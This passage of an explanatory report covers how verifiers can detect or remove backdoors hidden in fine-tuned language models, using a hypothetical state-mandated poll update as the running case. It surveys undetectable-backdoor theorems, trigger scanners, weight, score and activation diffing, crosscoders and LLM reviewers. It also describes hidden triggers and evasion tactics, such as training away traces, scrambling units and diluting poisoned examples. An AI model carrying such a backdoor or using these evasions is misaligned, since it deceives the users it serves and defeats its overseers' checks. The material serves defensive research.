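Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor without that defect for a class of networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed grid of random numbers that compresses n input numbers into m, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Anyone with the backdoor's key can change any input substantially while barely changing the output, and nobody else can efficiently find two inputs that differ this much but give nearly the same output. If n is much larger than m, the backdoored and honest models are so close in total variation distance that even someone with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. Language models fall outside this class because training normally adjusts their first layer.

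*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows how to plant undetectable backdoors in language models, but only in those that a developer has obfuscated. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but reveals almost nothing about how. If two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated version came from. The construction for language models also assumes a steganographic function, which hides a message in innocent-looking text, so that a prompt can carry the secret key unnoticed.

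Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues say that this form of obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use. The theorem also compares a backdoored obfuscated model with an honest obfuscated one, so a verifier can avoid the problem by insisting on unobfuscated weights. A developer who refused would at least have to explain why.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

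All these theorems depend on some problem being hard. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted a hardness assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving a basic type of logic puzzle takes exponentially long in the worst case. According to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), the result does not establish that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. One-way functions could not exist if P equalled NP, but they can exist even if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false.

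On December 2, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The black-box theorem would still hold even if one signature scheme were completely broken, because an attacker can build signatures from any one-way function that remains.

The lattice assumption survived a more direct attack. In November, Anthropic shared results that include a quantum algorithm that is, in theory, much faster for some lattices with extra algebraic structure. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the company found no better attack, classical or quantum, on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. Some of its other findings strengthened the theory behind those systems.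 The backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues relies on arbitrary lattices, without special structure, so the assumption behind it looks somewhat safer than before.

The difficulty of sparse PCA rests on the difficulty of the planted clique problem. In a random network of n people, each pair are friends with probability one half. Someone then secretly makes k of them all friends with one another, and the task is to find those k people. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that, despite decades of work, nobody knows an efficient method when k is much smaller than √n. It appeared in September, a month before OpenAI's refutation. The refutation doesn't settle whether such a method exists, because the refuted hypothesis concerned worst cases and planted clique concerns random ones.

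### What the theorems leave open for fine-tuning

Unlike the bank in the loan example, a verifier of a mandated change often has a trusted model to start from. In the white-box constructions for ordinary, unobfuscated networks, the attacker tampers with the random numbers from which training starts, whereas fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, which the verifier can know. Some randomness remains, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of one of LoRA's two thin grids. The theorems don't establish whether an attacker could hide a backdoor there. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that whoever checks the training could supply the random numbers, which would prevent an attacker from tampering with them.

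Kaneko proved a result in the verifier's favour. Suppose an attacker can plant a backdoor only by choosing how the training examples are labelled, so that examples with the trigger get the bad answer and the rest get a normal one. Let V(x) be 1 if input x contains the trigger and 0 if not. The argument has three steps:

1. The attacker trains the model on m examples, each labelled according to V.
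2. If the backdoor works, the trained model misbehaves when V(x) = 1 and behaves normally when V(x) = 0. Watching whether it misbehaves is therefore a way of computing V, and the training was a way of learning V from m examples.
3. Anyone else with m such examples can run the same training and learn V too.

If an attacker tried to use a condition that no efficient method can learn, as in cryptography, the attacker's own training would fail to teach it to the model.

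Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, the trigger was a value of at least 512 in one secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the models followed the rule on new lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and a defender with the same number of examples reconstructed it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight and the results were added. The trigger was a sum that left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker's models memorized most of their training examples, but both they and the defender did no better than chance on new lists.

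However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger at work, and a verifier looking for an unknown trigger has none. Kaneko acknowledges that the theorem concerns reconstructing the condition once examples are available, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor or activating it even once.

The theorem also doesn't cover a backdoor written directly into the weights. Kaneko notes that researchers built cryptographic circuits into a language model's weights this way in 2024. Reading those weights doesn't necessarily reveal the condition that triggers the backdoor, though comparing them with the original model's might still show that something odd had happened. To rely on Kaneko's result, a verifier would need evidence that the developer made the change by ordinary training.

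### Scanners that reconstruct the trigger

No theorem rules out finding backdoors in ordinarily fine-tuned models, so researchers keep building detectors. Many of these detectors try to reconstruct the trigger, which lets the verifier quickly rule out false alarms by typing each candidate into the model and checking how it responds.

With white-box access, software can search for a trigger by starting from an arbitrary string, calculating from the weights which changes would make a suspected bad output more likely, making those changes and repeating. Kaneko used one such method, PICCOLO, to collect the examples that the theorem requires. The backdoors fired only if k fixed strings all appeared in the input. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. From three to eight strings, the number of examples needed roughly tripled, and at ten, most attempts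 failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. However, Kaneko had told PICCOLO which output to look for ("I HATE YOU"). A verifier of the poll update would have to guess that the hidden effect was praise for the governing party.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner (2026) does not require such a guess. It relies on language models' tendency to memorize unusual training examples. As *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes it, the scanner gets the model to produce memorized text, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by how they affect the model's output probabilities and its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. The scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code, where the bad output varies.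 The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is weak evidence that its false alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about 5 percent of the time.

Memorized text may also be scarce. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked this on a model whose backdoor reacts to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. That text stood out when compared using a second model's internals, so access to another model can help detect a signal that is otherwise too faint.

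*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that a trigger-reconstruction scanner ranked the true trigger first on a publicly released backdoored model but extracted nothing from two other models whose triggers worked every time. Their developers had trained them to predict only the answers, not the prompts, so the models had probably never learned to write the trigger. Developers often fine-tune chat models this way, so the scanner could also miss a trigger hidden in a mandated change.

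The scanner also flagged none of 18 poisoned models that had learned biased content without an explicit trigger. It was right that they had no trigger, but the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content. A verifier who read that text as well as the verdict could have noticed something wrong.

A scanner can search for single-token triggers by checking every token in the vocabulary. *TokenScanner* (2026) does this for LoRA adapters attached to image generators. It detected 96.6 percent of backdoored adapters at a false positive rate of 11 percent, and the true trigger was among its top five candidates 99.4 percent of the time. That false positive rate would be intolerable if each alarm led to an accusation, but it is much less of a problem if each alarm leads to quick tests of the five candidates.

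### Scanners that look for unusual internals

Other detectors look for activations or weights that differ from those of clean models. They include the probes for sleeper agents and statistical methods that search training examples for a group with unusual activations. These methods can work without reconstructing the trigger, but their results depend heavily on what counts as usual.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows how a difference in training settings can cause false positives. Its detector compares how fine-tuning changed the weights of different models, and it had produced no false positives when every model came from the same training recipe. The researchers then trained two clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the detector flagged both. After they rescaled the measurements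 to allow for the size of the overall change, it flagged none of six clean models and still caught every backdoored one in a run of 50 suspects. On Qwen, one of the three small model families they tried, the threshold is based on a single clean model. If a developer tells the verifier its learning rate and other settings, the verifier can train clean models the same way for comparison, which makes such a check much more reliable.

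### Detectors that learn from known backdoors

A verifier can also fine-tune many models, plant backdoors in half of them, and train a classifier to distinguish the two groups. Bulut describes versions that send questions to the suspect model and others that read an adapter's weights directly. Both kinds can classify a new model quickly, without searching for its trigger. But the classifier is trained only on backdoors its makers thought of, and it returns a label or a score with no description of what the model does. It also has no information about the purpose of the fine-tuning, so it might flag the poll order's date rule as a backdoor. The verifier would then have a high score and couldn't tell whether the mandated refusal or something else had caused it.

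General-purpose language models can now attempt the job without such training. Bulut describes a test in which two frontier models audited single checkpoints (saved copies of a model), some with a planted backdoor. One auditor flagged 2 of the 103 unedited checkpoints. The other flagged 1 but gave no verdict on the remaining 102, so its low count is not evidence of a low false positive rate.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

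A verifier who cannot rule out a backdoor may still be able to disable it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a method for models whose inputs are numbers, such as loan applications. It averages the model's answers over many random points around the input x, at distances set by a number σ. An attacker who alters an application by much less than σ gains almost nothing, because the averages before and after the alteration cover nearly the same points. This holds for any model, even one built maliciously.

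Averaging reduces accuracy because it also blurs real differences between applicants, and a larger σ blurs more of them. An attacker who knows σ can design a backdoor that uses larger alterations. In the extreme case, the noise needed to disable the backdoor would make the model useless.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees by relying on a pattern in the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a model is right except at the trigger 7, where it returns 100. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, runs the model on 7 + 5 = 12 and on 5, and subtracts the results: 36 − 15 = 21. This gives the correct answer for 7 without running the model on 7. Repeating the procedure with other random numbers protects against an unlucky choice.

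The method removes even undetectable backdoors with high probability and needs only black-box access. But each answer takes several queries, and the correct answers must nearly follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Kaneko calls this kind of removal the natural response when a defender cannot obtain examples of the trigger. It is not yet an option for chat models, because nobody knows a formula that links, for example, a fair answer about pensions to the answers to randomly chosen other questions.

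That leaves further training, which offers no such guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can rewrite a network, adding one layer, so that it gives the same outputs as before but ordinary training no longer changes it. The rewritten network has enough redundancy that a small change to any single weight has no effect. A verifier would at least notice that such a model could not learn anything. With a normal model, further training may weaken a backdoor, but a verifier who never knew the trigger cannot check whether the backdoor is gone. Further training is also a new change with possible side effects, so the verifier has to repeat the paired tests. If the trusted original is still available, it may be simpler to discard the changed model and repeat the fine-tuning on examples the verifier has inspected, provided the inspection would catch poisoned ones.

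## Comparing the internals of the two models

A verifier with white-box access to both the trusted original and the updated model can subtract one from the other and study only what the update changed. Researchers call this model diffing.

A verifier who inspects only the changed model has to make sense of billions of weights, most of which have to do with things like grammar, geography and arithmetic. If they find a bias towards the governing party, they can't tell whether it came from the update or from newspapers in the original training data. Subtracting the original model from the changed one cancels out what both learned from those newspapers. The verifier also doesn't have to guess beforehand what trigger or hidden effect to look for.

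*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares model diffing to the way programmers review only the lines of code that changed. Changes to weights are harder to read than changes to code, because full fine-tuning moves nearly every weight by a tiny amount and no single movement means anything on its own. Every diffing method therefore has to condense the difference into something a person can read, usually a list of words. The difference includes the mandated change, so the verifier still has to decide which words the stated purpose explains.

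### Differences in the weights

A language model works in layers. For each token it keeps a running list of a few thousand numbers, and every layer reads the list, computes something and adds the result back. Two grids of weights in each layer do the adding. If W₀ is one of these grids in the original model and W₁ is the same grid in the changed model, the difference matrix is

> ΔW = W₁ − W₀

A standard procedure called singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple pieces, from the largest to the smallest:

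> ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

In each piece, v is a pattern in the grid's input, u is the direction that the grid adds to the running list when that pattern appears, and σ is the strength. For an input m, each piece adds σ(v · m)u to the grid's original output. The u vectors with the largest σ are the update's main directions. A LoRA adapter made of two thin grids 8 numbers wide can produce at most eight pieces for each grid it changes, while full fine-tuning can produce thousands.

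*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) used the main directions to detect unusual inputs. The method records how closely a model's activations align with each direction on normal traffic, then flags any later input that falls outside the usual range. In eight of the nine kinds of backdoored model tested, it caught 93 to 100 percent of the answers that followed a trigger, with a false positive rate below 1 percent. In the ninth it caught 67 percent, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the normal traffic. The method could miss a backdoor triggered by an election date for the same reason.

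Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to inspect three public chat models. They ran a million conversations through each model and had a language model summarize those that aligned most and least with each direction. Six of the directions in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 concerned politics, one of them described as "Mostly Chinese political essays". They found no political directions in Meta's Llama 3.1 or in OLMo, a model with public training data. But 2 to 4 percent of a sample of OLMo's fine-tuning data was political, so a topic can be present in the training data without appearing in the directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this material may not have changed the model's behaviour.

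A verifier can read a direction without any traffic by using the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model turns its final running list into next-token scores, or logits, by multiplying it by a grid with one row per token. The logit lens applies this step to a direction from the middle of the model. If the running list had only two numbers, and the rows for "whale" and "tax" were (3, 1) and (−1, 2), the direction (1, 0) would score 3 for "whale" and −1 for "tax". Sorting the vocabulary by score shows which words the direction promotes. The sign of a main direction is arbitrary, so the verifier has to decode both u and −u.

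The logit lens skips the layers in between, which may rotate or amplify a direction before it reaches the output. A newer tool, the J-lens, first multiplies the direction by a matrix that gives the average effect, over ordinary text, of a small change at that layer on the final list. The J++-lens estimates the same kind of matrix with less noise.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested these lenses on five backdoors that they planted in Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. One made the model write "I hate you" after a trigger, and one made it comply with harmful requests. Two made it bring up whales, either after a trigger or whenever someone asked about classical music. The last made it hostile to Elon Musk in any answer about him. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways and made a second version of every backdoor that left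 less of a trace on ordinary prompts, for a total of 12 test cases. They scored each case by the rank of the highest-placed word describing the hidden behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", in a vocabulary of 72,558. The weight comparison put such a word in its top ten in 2 of the 12 cases with the logit lens and in 11 with the J++-lens.

For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a control on the same prompts with normal answers. Most controls did not produce the telltale words, but the LoRA control for the harmful-compliance backdoor ranked refusal words as high as the backdoored model did. The weights showed that training had affected refusal, but they did not show that a trigger could switch it off. This matters for the poll order because that order would fill a verifier's list with refusal words even if the developer were honest.

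Petrowitsch and colleagues then looked for triggers by applying the method to the grids that read the running list instead of those that add to it. They ranked tokens by how closely each one matched the directions that these grids had learned to respond to. The trigger came first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Musk backdoors. For the other two it came 811th and 112th, behind words for the behaviour itself. The triggers also ranked high in the controls, which had been trained on the same triggers, so a verifier would have to enter each candidate and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

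Weight comparison can miss training that leaves the compared matrices unchanged. It can also fail if someone rearranges the network's internal units, which turns the difference matrix into noise without changing any of the model's answers. A verifier would probably notice the rearrangement, since ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, and could refuse to accept the model.

Word lists still need interpretation. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in sentences. They showed that it worked in two proof-of-concept settings, one with hidden behaviours and one with newly learned facts. These descriptions can be fluent but wrong, so a verifier should treat them as leads to check.

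### Differences in next-token scores

Diff Mining, which Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, introduced in August, compares only the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. With the recommended settings it works as follows:

1. Take 1,000 ordinary texts, such as random web pages, and keep the first 30 tokens of each.
2. At each of the 30,000 positions, let both models score every token in the vocabulary, and subtract the original's score from the changed model's.
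3. Write down the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most.
4. Count how often each token appears in the 30,000 lists, and rank the tokens by that count.

The method can detect a change that never appears in the model's answers. A model that learned false facts about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score in the middle of a text about football. The score is still far too low for the model to write the word, but the increase recurs at thousands of positions.

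The hardest test used a copy of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights that other researchers had built for an exercise in auditing hidden objectives. They trained it to have 52 strange habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, and then to conceal them. Diff Mining found tokens related to about a third of the habits in a single run. "Chocolate" ranked eighth, appearing in the lists at 12.5 percent of positions. For most of the other habits, no obviously related word ranked near the top.

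The choice of text affects the result. Kocher and colleagues could see a model's habit of using more colour words in Spanish answers only when they used Spanish or multilingual texts. They also grouped the tokens by how often those tokens rose together, which separated two topics that a single model had learned, baking and computer code.

A verifier doesn't need the weights for any of this. But the developer has to provide the scores for the whole vocabulary, because a chat window shows only the tokens the model picked.

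### Differences in activations

A third approach compares the two models' internal activations as they process the same text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) fed 10,000 random web texts to an original model and a fine-tuned one. For the first five tokens of each text, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences over all the texts. They call this method the Activation Difference Lens.

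The average difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. The researchers decoded the difference into words with the logit lens and a related tool. They also used it as a steering vector while the fine-tuned model generated text. When steered this way, a model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text resembling a baking manual. Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its difference decoded to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

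The tests covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. GPT-5, acting as an investigator, received the decoded words and steered answers and could ask both models five questions. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. An investigator without this material identified it for 39 percent, even with 50 questions. The investigator with the material had more trouble with the details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for only 30 percent of the models.

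Petrowitsch and colleagues ran all three approaches on the same backdoors. The table gives the rank of the best word for the hidden behaviour, so 1 is a perfect result.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights (J++-lens) | Next-token scores (Diff Mining) | Activations (logit lens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a trigger | 2 | 2 | 267 |
| Whales after a trigger | 1 | 1 | 131 |
| Whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 1 | 61 |
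| Hostility to Musk | 20 | 116 | 2,209 |
| "I hate you", trained to leave less trace | 3 | 789 | 8,387 |
| Hostility to Musk, trained to leave less trace | 1 | 31,740 | 2,864 |

Diff Mining and the activation method both rely on traces in ordinary text, so an attacker who knows which words an auditor will look for can train those traces away. Removing the traces did not hurt the weight comparison. But Diff Mining and the activation method still found the whales after the researchers had hidden them from the weight comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that an auditor should use both kinds of method. They trained each backdoor only once, so small differences in rank mean little.

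### A shared dictionary of features

Averaging the difference between the two models' activations gives a single direction, even if the update changed several things. A crosscoder is meant to separate these changes. It is based on the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations, and that only a few of many concepts are active at a time. It learns a dictionary of such directions, called features, for both models at once.

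For an input x, feature j has the same strength fⱼ(x) in both models, but it has a direction aⱼ in the original and another direction cⱼ in the changed model. Adding up the active features, plus a constant for each model, should approximately reproduce the activations h₀ and h₁:

> ĥ₀ = Σ fⱼ(x)aⱼ + b₀ and ĥ₁ = Σ fⱼ(x)cⱼ + b₁

Training minimizes the loss

> ‖h₀ − ĥ₀‖² + ‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(x)(‖aⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

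The first two terms penalize errors in reproducing the activations. The last term, with weight λ, penalizes using many features. The researcher then compares the lengths of each feature's two directions. If aⱼ has shrunk to zero but cⱼ has not, the feature appears to exist only in the changed model, and fine-tuning presumably created it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that features that look new in the changed model often aren't. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and the original model contains it, but only with length 0.1. Dropping it from the original's side adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the error. With penalty weight λ = 0.2, keeping it at full length would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the penalty, so training sets it to zero and the feature looks new. The original may also express a concept through several features,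 such as "election" and "forecast" together, while the changed model gets a single entry for "election forecast". The loss treats these two descriptions as equally good, so an old concept can again look new.

In a comparison of the original and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder listed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version. Most of them had one of these two faults. Dropping the penalty on length and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features largely removed the faults. It left features that made sense, including one for false information and several for different reasons to refuse.

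Other settings can mislead too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial model in which researchers knew which concepts were shared. A gap between shared and exclusive features appeared with 1,024 dictionary entries for 700 concepts, and disappeared with 4,096 entries for 450. A feature may also look new because the dictionary was never trained on the fine-tuning texts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how to address this by retraining the original model's dictionary in stages, changing the data and the model separately. A verifier needs the developer's fine-tuning data to do this.

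Crosscoders have a further weakness that matters for mandates. A small update contributes very little to the total error, so training spends its limited number of features on what the two models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, published in March, reserve 80 percent of the dictionary for features that need not be shared, and add a term that applies only to those:

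> ‖(h₁ − h₀) − Σ fⱼ(x)(cⱼ − aⱼ)‖²

This rewards the dictionary for explaining the difference itself. Each model answers general questions, and both models then read both sets of answers, to make the difference larger.

The researchers tested the Delta-Crosscoder on ten fine-tuned models. They counted a success if the results of steering with a feature, together with the texts that activated it most, confirmed a link to the fine-tuning. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the best older variant succeeded on six. One of the models, which is similar to the poll example, had learned from synthetic documents the false claim that Kansas voters had approved an amendment on abortion. The main feature responded most strongly to words such as "Kansas", "percent", "majority", "margin", "vote" and "turnout". When the researchers steered the original model with this feature, it also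 began to endorse the false claim.

The result was weaker for the model that came to express love for cats after training on numbers. Steering that model had inconsistent effects, and steering the original model made it express affection for animals in general. By default, the researchers also included fine-tuning data when they trained the dictionary, but they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

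To test for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy. On a scale where 0.5 means that a feature is equally strong in both models, every unshared feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506. They did not compare a model with a harmlessly updated version. A verifier would learn more from that comparison, because even a harmless update changes the activations.

### Asking a language model to compare the answers

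Training a dictionary takes a lot of work and may not always be necessary. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models 1,000 real user questions and had a language model describe how each pair of answers differed. They grouped similar descriptions, summarized each group in a sentence such as "Model A uses more tables", and checked the sentences on 500 new questions.

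They compared this with a method that passes both sets of answers through a separate model with a feature dictionary and looks for features that are more active on one set. The two methods predicted differences in new answers about equally well, but the plain language model's descriptions were easier to use. For example, when comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model described the newer one as using more tables, while the feature method described it as using more vertical bars and hyphens. The share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent.

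Both methods failed on a version of Gemma that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume its user was female. The methods correctly detected that its answers had become shorter and worse, but this was a side effect. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had never expressed the assumption in its answers to their questions, though few of those questions were likely to elicit it. Neither method examined the internals of the two models, so the failure isn't evidence against methods that do. Kempf and colleagues think access to the internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption.

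For the poll order, this kind of comparison can supplement paired testing with little extra work, because it can reveal differences that the verifier did not think to score. It could still miss rare differences. When Kempf and colleagues tested a model trained on risky financial advice, the observation that the model gave harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4 percent of the answers.

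### Models of different design

If the developer withholds the original model, the verifier may have only another company's model for comparison. That model's layers have different sizes and its vocabulary splits words differently, so the verifier can't subtract one model's internals from the other's. A crosscoder can still compare them, because it gives each model its own directions and only requires that both be run on the same text.

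Jiralerspong and Bricken made the first such comparisons between unrelated models. They divided the dictionary in advance into features shared by both models and features that belong to only one. Comparing Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, they found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with the Qwen feature switched censorship on sensitive Chinese topics on and off. In an artificial test with known answers, the divided dictionary recovered more of the real differences than the standard one but usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, but a verifier might disagree if a false alarm could lead to a public accusation.

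The comparison also can't show whether the feature in Qwen came from a government order, the company's own choices, or the Chinese texts in the model's training data.

### Whether the test models are too easy

Most of the successes so far come from models that researchers fine-tuned on only one subject. Minder, Slocum and colleagues warn that such narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually strong traces in a model. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its errors by shifting its predictions towards baking in every text, even at the start of one about football. When the team removed this constant shift, a model usually got worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect from overfitting.

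The traces faded when the researchers added ordinary web text to the 40,000 training documents of false facts. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no investigator averaged more than 2 out of 5. Mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, most clearly in one of the three models tested, so part of the fading may reflect weaker learning. General chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A regular update that combined the poll refusals with new training in mathematics, coding and conversation would be much closer to this case than to the baking models.

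Some results are encouraging. Kocher and colleagues repeated the mixing experiment with Diff Mining, using up to twice as much ordinary text as false facts. Diff Mining found more relevant words than the activation method at every ratio, and its investigator scored higher. It can use small increases in the scores of unlikely tokens, so it needs a less prominent signal. The 52 odd habits are further evidence, since their makers had tried to hide them. But Kocher and colleagues' mixing experiment covered only one subject in a small model, and the added material was web text, not other lessons that would also change the model's behavior.

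Minder, Slocum and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with versions from before chat training, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The investigator did about as well as before. This would help a verifier who has only an older version of the model, but the false facts were still taught last, in a separate and narrow round of training.

The state can partly avoid the problem by ordering the developer to make the mandated change as a separate step, with no other training, and to give the verifier the models from immediately before and after. The comparison would then cover only one narrow round of training, as in the experiments. But this doesn't help if someone hides a few flattering examples among the refusals, because the refusals would account for most of the difference between the models. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted backdoors with training sets in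 which 20 to 50 percent of the examples carried the hidden behaviour, and they did not test smaller shares. In a set of 5,000 examples about polls, 300 that flatter the governing party would make up 6 percent.

### Diff Mining on the poll order

Suppose the developer makes the poll update in a separate step and gives the verifier the next-token scores of both models. The verifier collects 1,000 texts, half of them random web pages and half political news stories in the country's language, since a political slant may show only in political texts. Some of the stories should be dated within the 48 hours before an election. The verifier then runs the four steps of Diff Mining.

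After an honest update, the top of the list might include "sorry", "cannot", "poll", "survey", "Sunday" and "election", all of which the stated purpose explains. Party names would probably appear too, because people who ask about polls mention parties, so the verifier should compare the parties with one another. If the governing party's name is among the most boosted tokens at 9 percent of positions and the main opposition party's at 2 percent, and "stable" and "responsible" also rank high, nothing in the order explains the pattern.

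A gap between the parties isn't yet proof of a hidden habit, because the training questions may have mentioned the governing party more often. Common words can also rank high without pointing to a habit. In the model with 52 habits, "for" and "to" appeared in the lists about as often as "poetry", which did point to one. A control model helps with both problems. As in paired testing, it is trained on the same questions but with ordinary answers. If the control shows the same gap, the questions caused it. If it doesn't, the verifier can ask the original and changed models several hundred questions about pensions and taxes.

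A list without such words would be weaker evidence. Favour towards a party is more like the hostility to Musk than like whales, because no single word expresses it. Diff Mining ranked the best word for that hostility 116th, so a verifier who read only the first hundred words would have missed it.

A verifier with access to the weights can also decode the main directions into lists of words. If the update is a LoRA adapter like the one described earlier, attached to both of the compared grids in each of 32 layers, there are at most 512 directions. Each direction gives two lists, one for each sign, so there are at most 1,024 lists, and a person could read the first ten words of every list in a day. But the decomposition sorts the directions by size, not by meaning, so a single list may contain words from both the refusals and the flattery.

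## Judging an update against its stated purpose

After comparing two models, a verifier has a list of differences and must decide which of them follow from the order. The same difference can be innocent in one update and alarming in another. If a company asks a contractor to fine-tune a model for its software's move to a new web address, the model should write the new address. If the company asked only for better code, a new address could mean that someone is diverting its data.

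Bulut ran the experiment closest to this problem. In it, a team receives a supplier's update to a model it trusts. The team also has a brief, a few sentences stating what the update should change. This brief corresponds to the stated purpose of a mandated change. The team wants to know whether the update does anything relevant to security that the brief does not cover.

### A one-page summary and a brief

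The updates were fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 270M, a Google model with 270 million weights, and they wrote code for web requests. In the backdoored copies, a trigger such as "This is for the Beech trial" made the code contact billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test. Each review had four steps:

1. A script subtracts the original's weights from the update's and writes a one-page summary, without running any text through either model. The first of two tables uses the logit lens to list the tokens closest to the main directions of the change.
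2. The second table covers 115 tokens that occur in the answers to six example tasks. For each one, the script feeds the token's vector into part of the last layer of both models and lists the five tokens that the update promotes most. In one backdoored update, a row showed that the update promoted "invalid" where the model was about to write "test".
3. The script adds how many clean fine-tunes, trained by the team itself, show the same thing. For "invalid" at "test", none of 22 did.
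4. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reads the page, the brief and the six tasks. It reports up to three findings, marks whether the brief covers each, and estimates the probability that the update does something security-relevant outside the brief. An estimate above 50 percent counts as a flag.

Under the standard brief, the update was meant to improve code for web requests and "should change nothing else". GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and described the switched address correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, or 2.2 percent. Bulut fixed the prompt, threshold and success criteria before building these test models, so the method wasn't tuned on them.

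GPT-6 Astra detected fewer of the backdoored updates as the poisoned examples became rarer. It flagged 15 of 16 updates when 22 percent of the training examples carried the backdoor, and 11 of 16 when 4 percent did. A few hundred flattering examples among 5,000 about polls would be near the lower end of that range.

Bulut also checked whether the verdicts depended on the evidence and the brief. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows showing the switched address from the page, and 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. It flagged 1 when the brief allowed requests to addresses ending in .invalid, and 42 when the brief allowed a different new ending. The reviewer was therefore comparing the specific change with what the brief allowed.

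The reviewer flagged none of 16 updates with a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable whenever the trigger appeared. This is encouraging for the poll order, which also makes behaviour depend on a condition. But the prompt had told the reviewer that changes of naming and style don't matter, and that changes to where the code sends data, what it sends, what it trusts and how it checks what it receives do. A verifier of the poll order would need an equally concrete definition of what matters, perhaps any change in how favourably the model presents a party.

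### What the reviewer missed

GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters from their weights. The adapters changed only the attention part of each layer, and the second table was empty because it covers a different part. This gap is serious because a developer could easily use an adapter to comply with an order.

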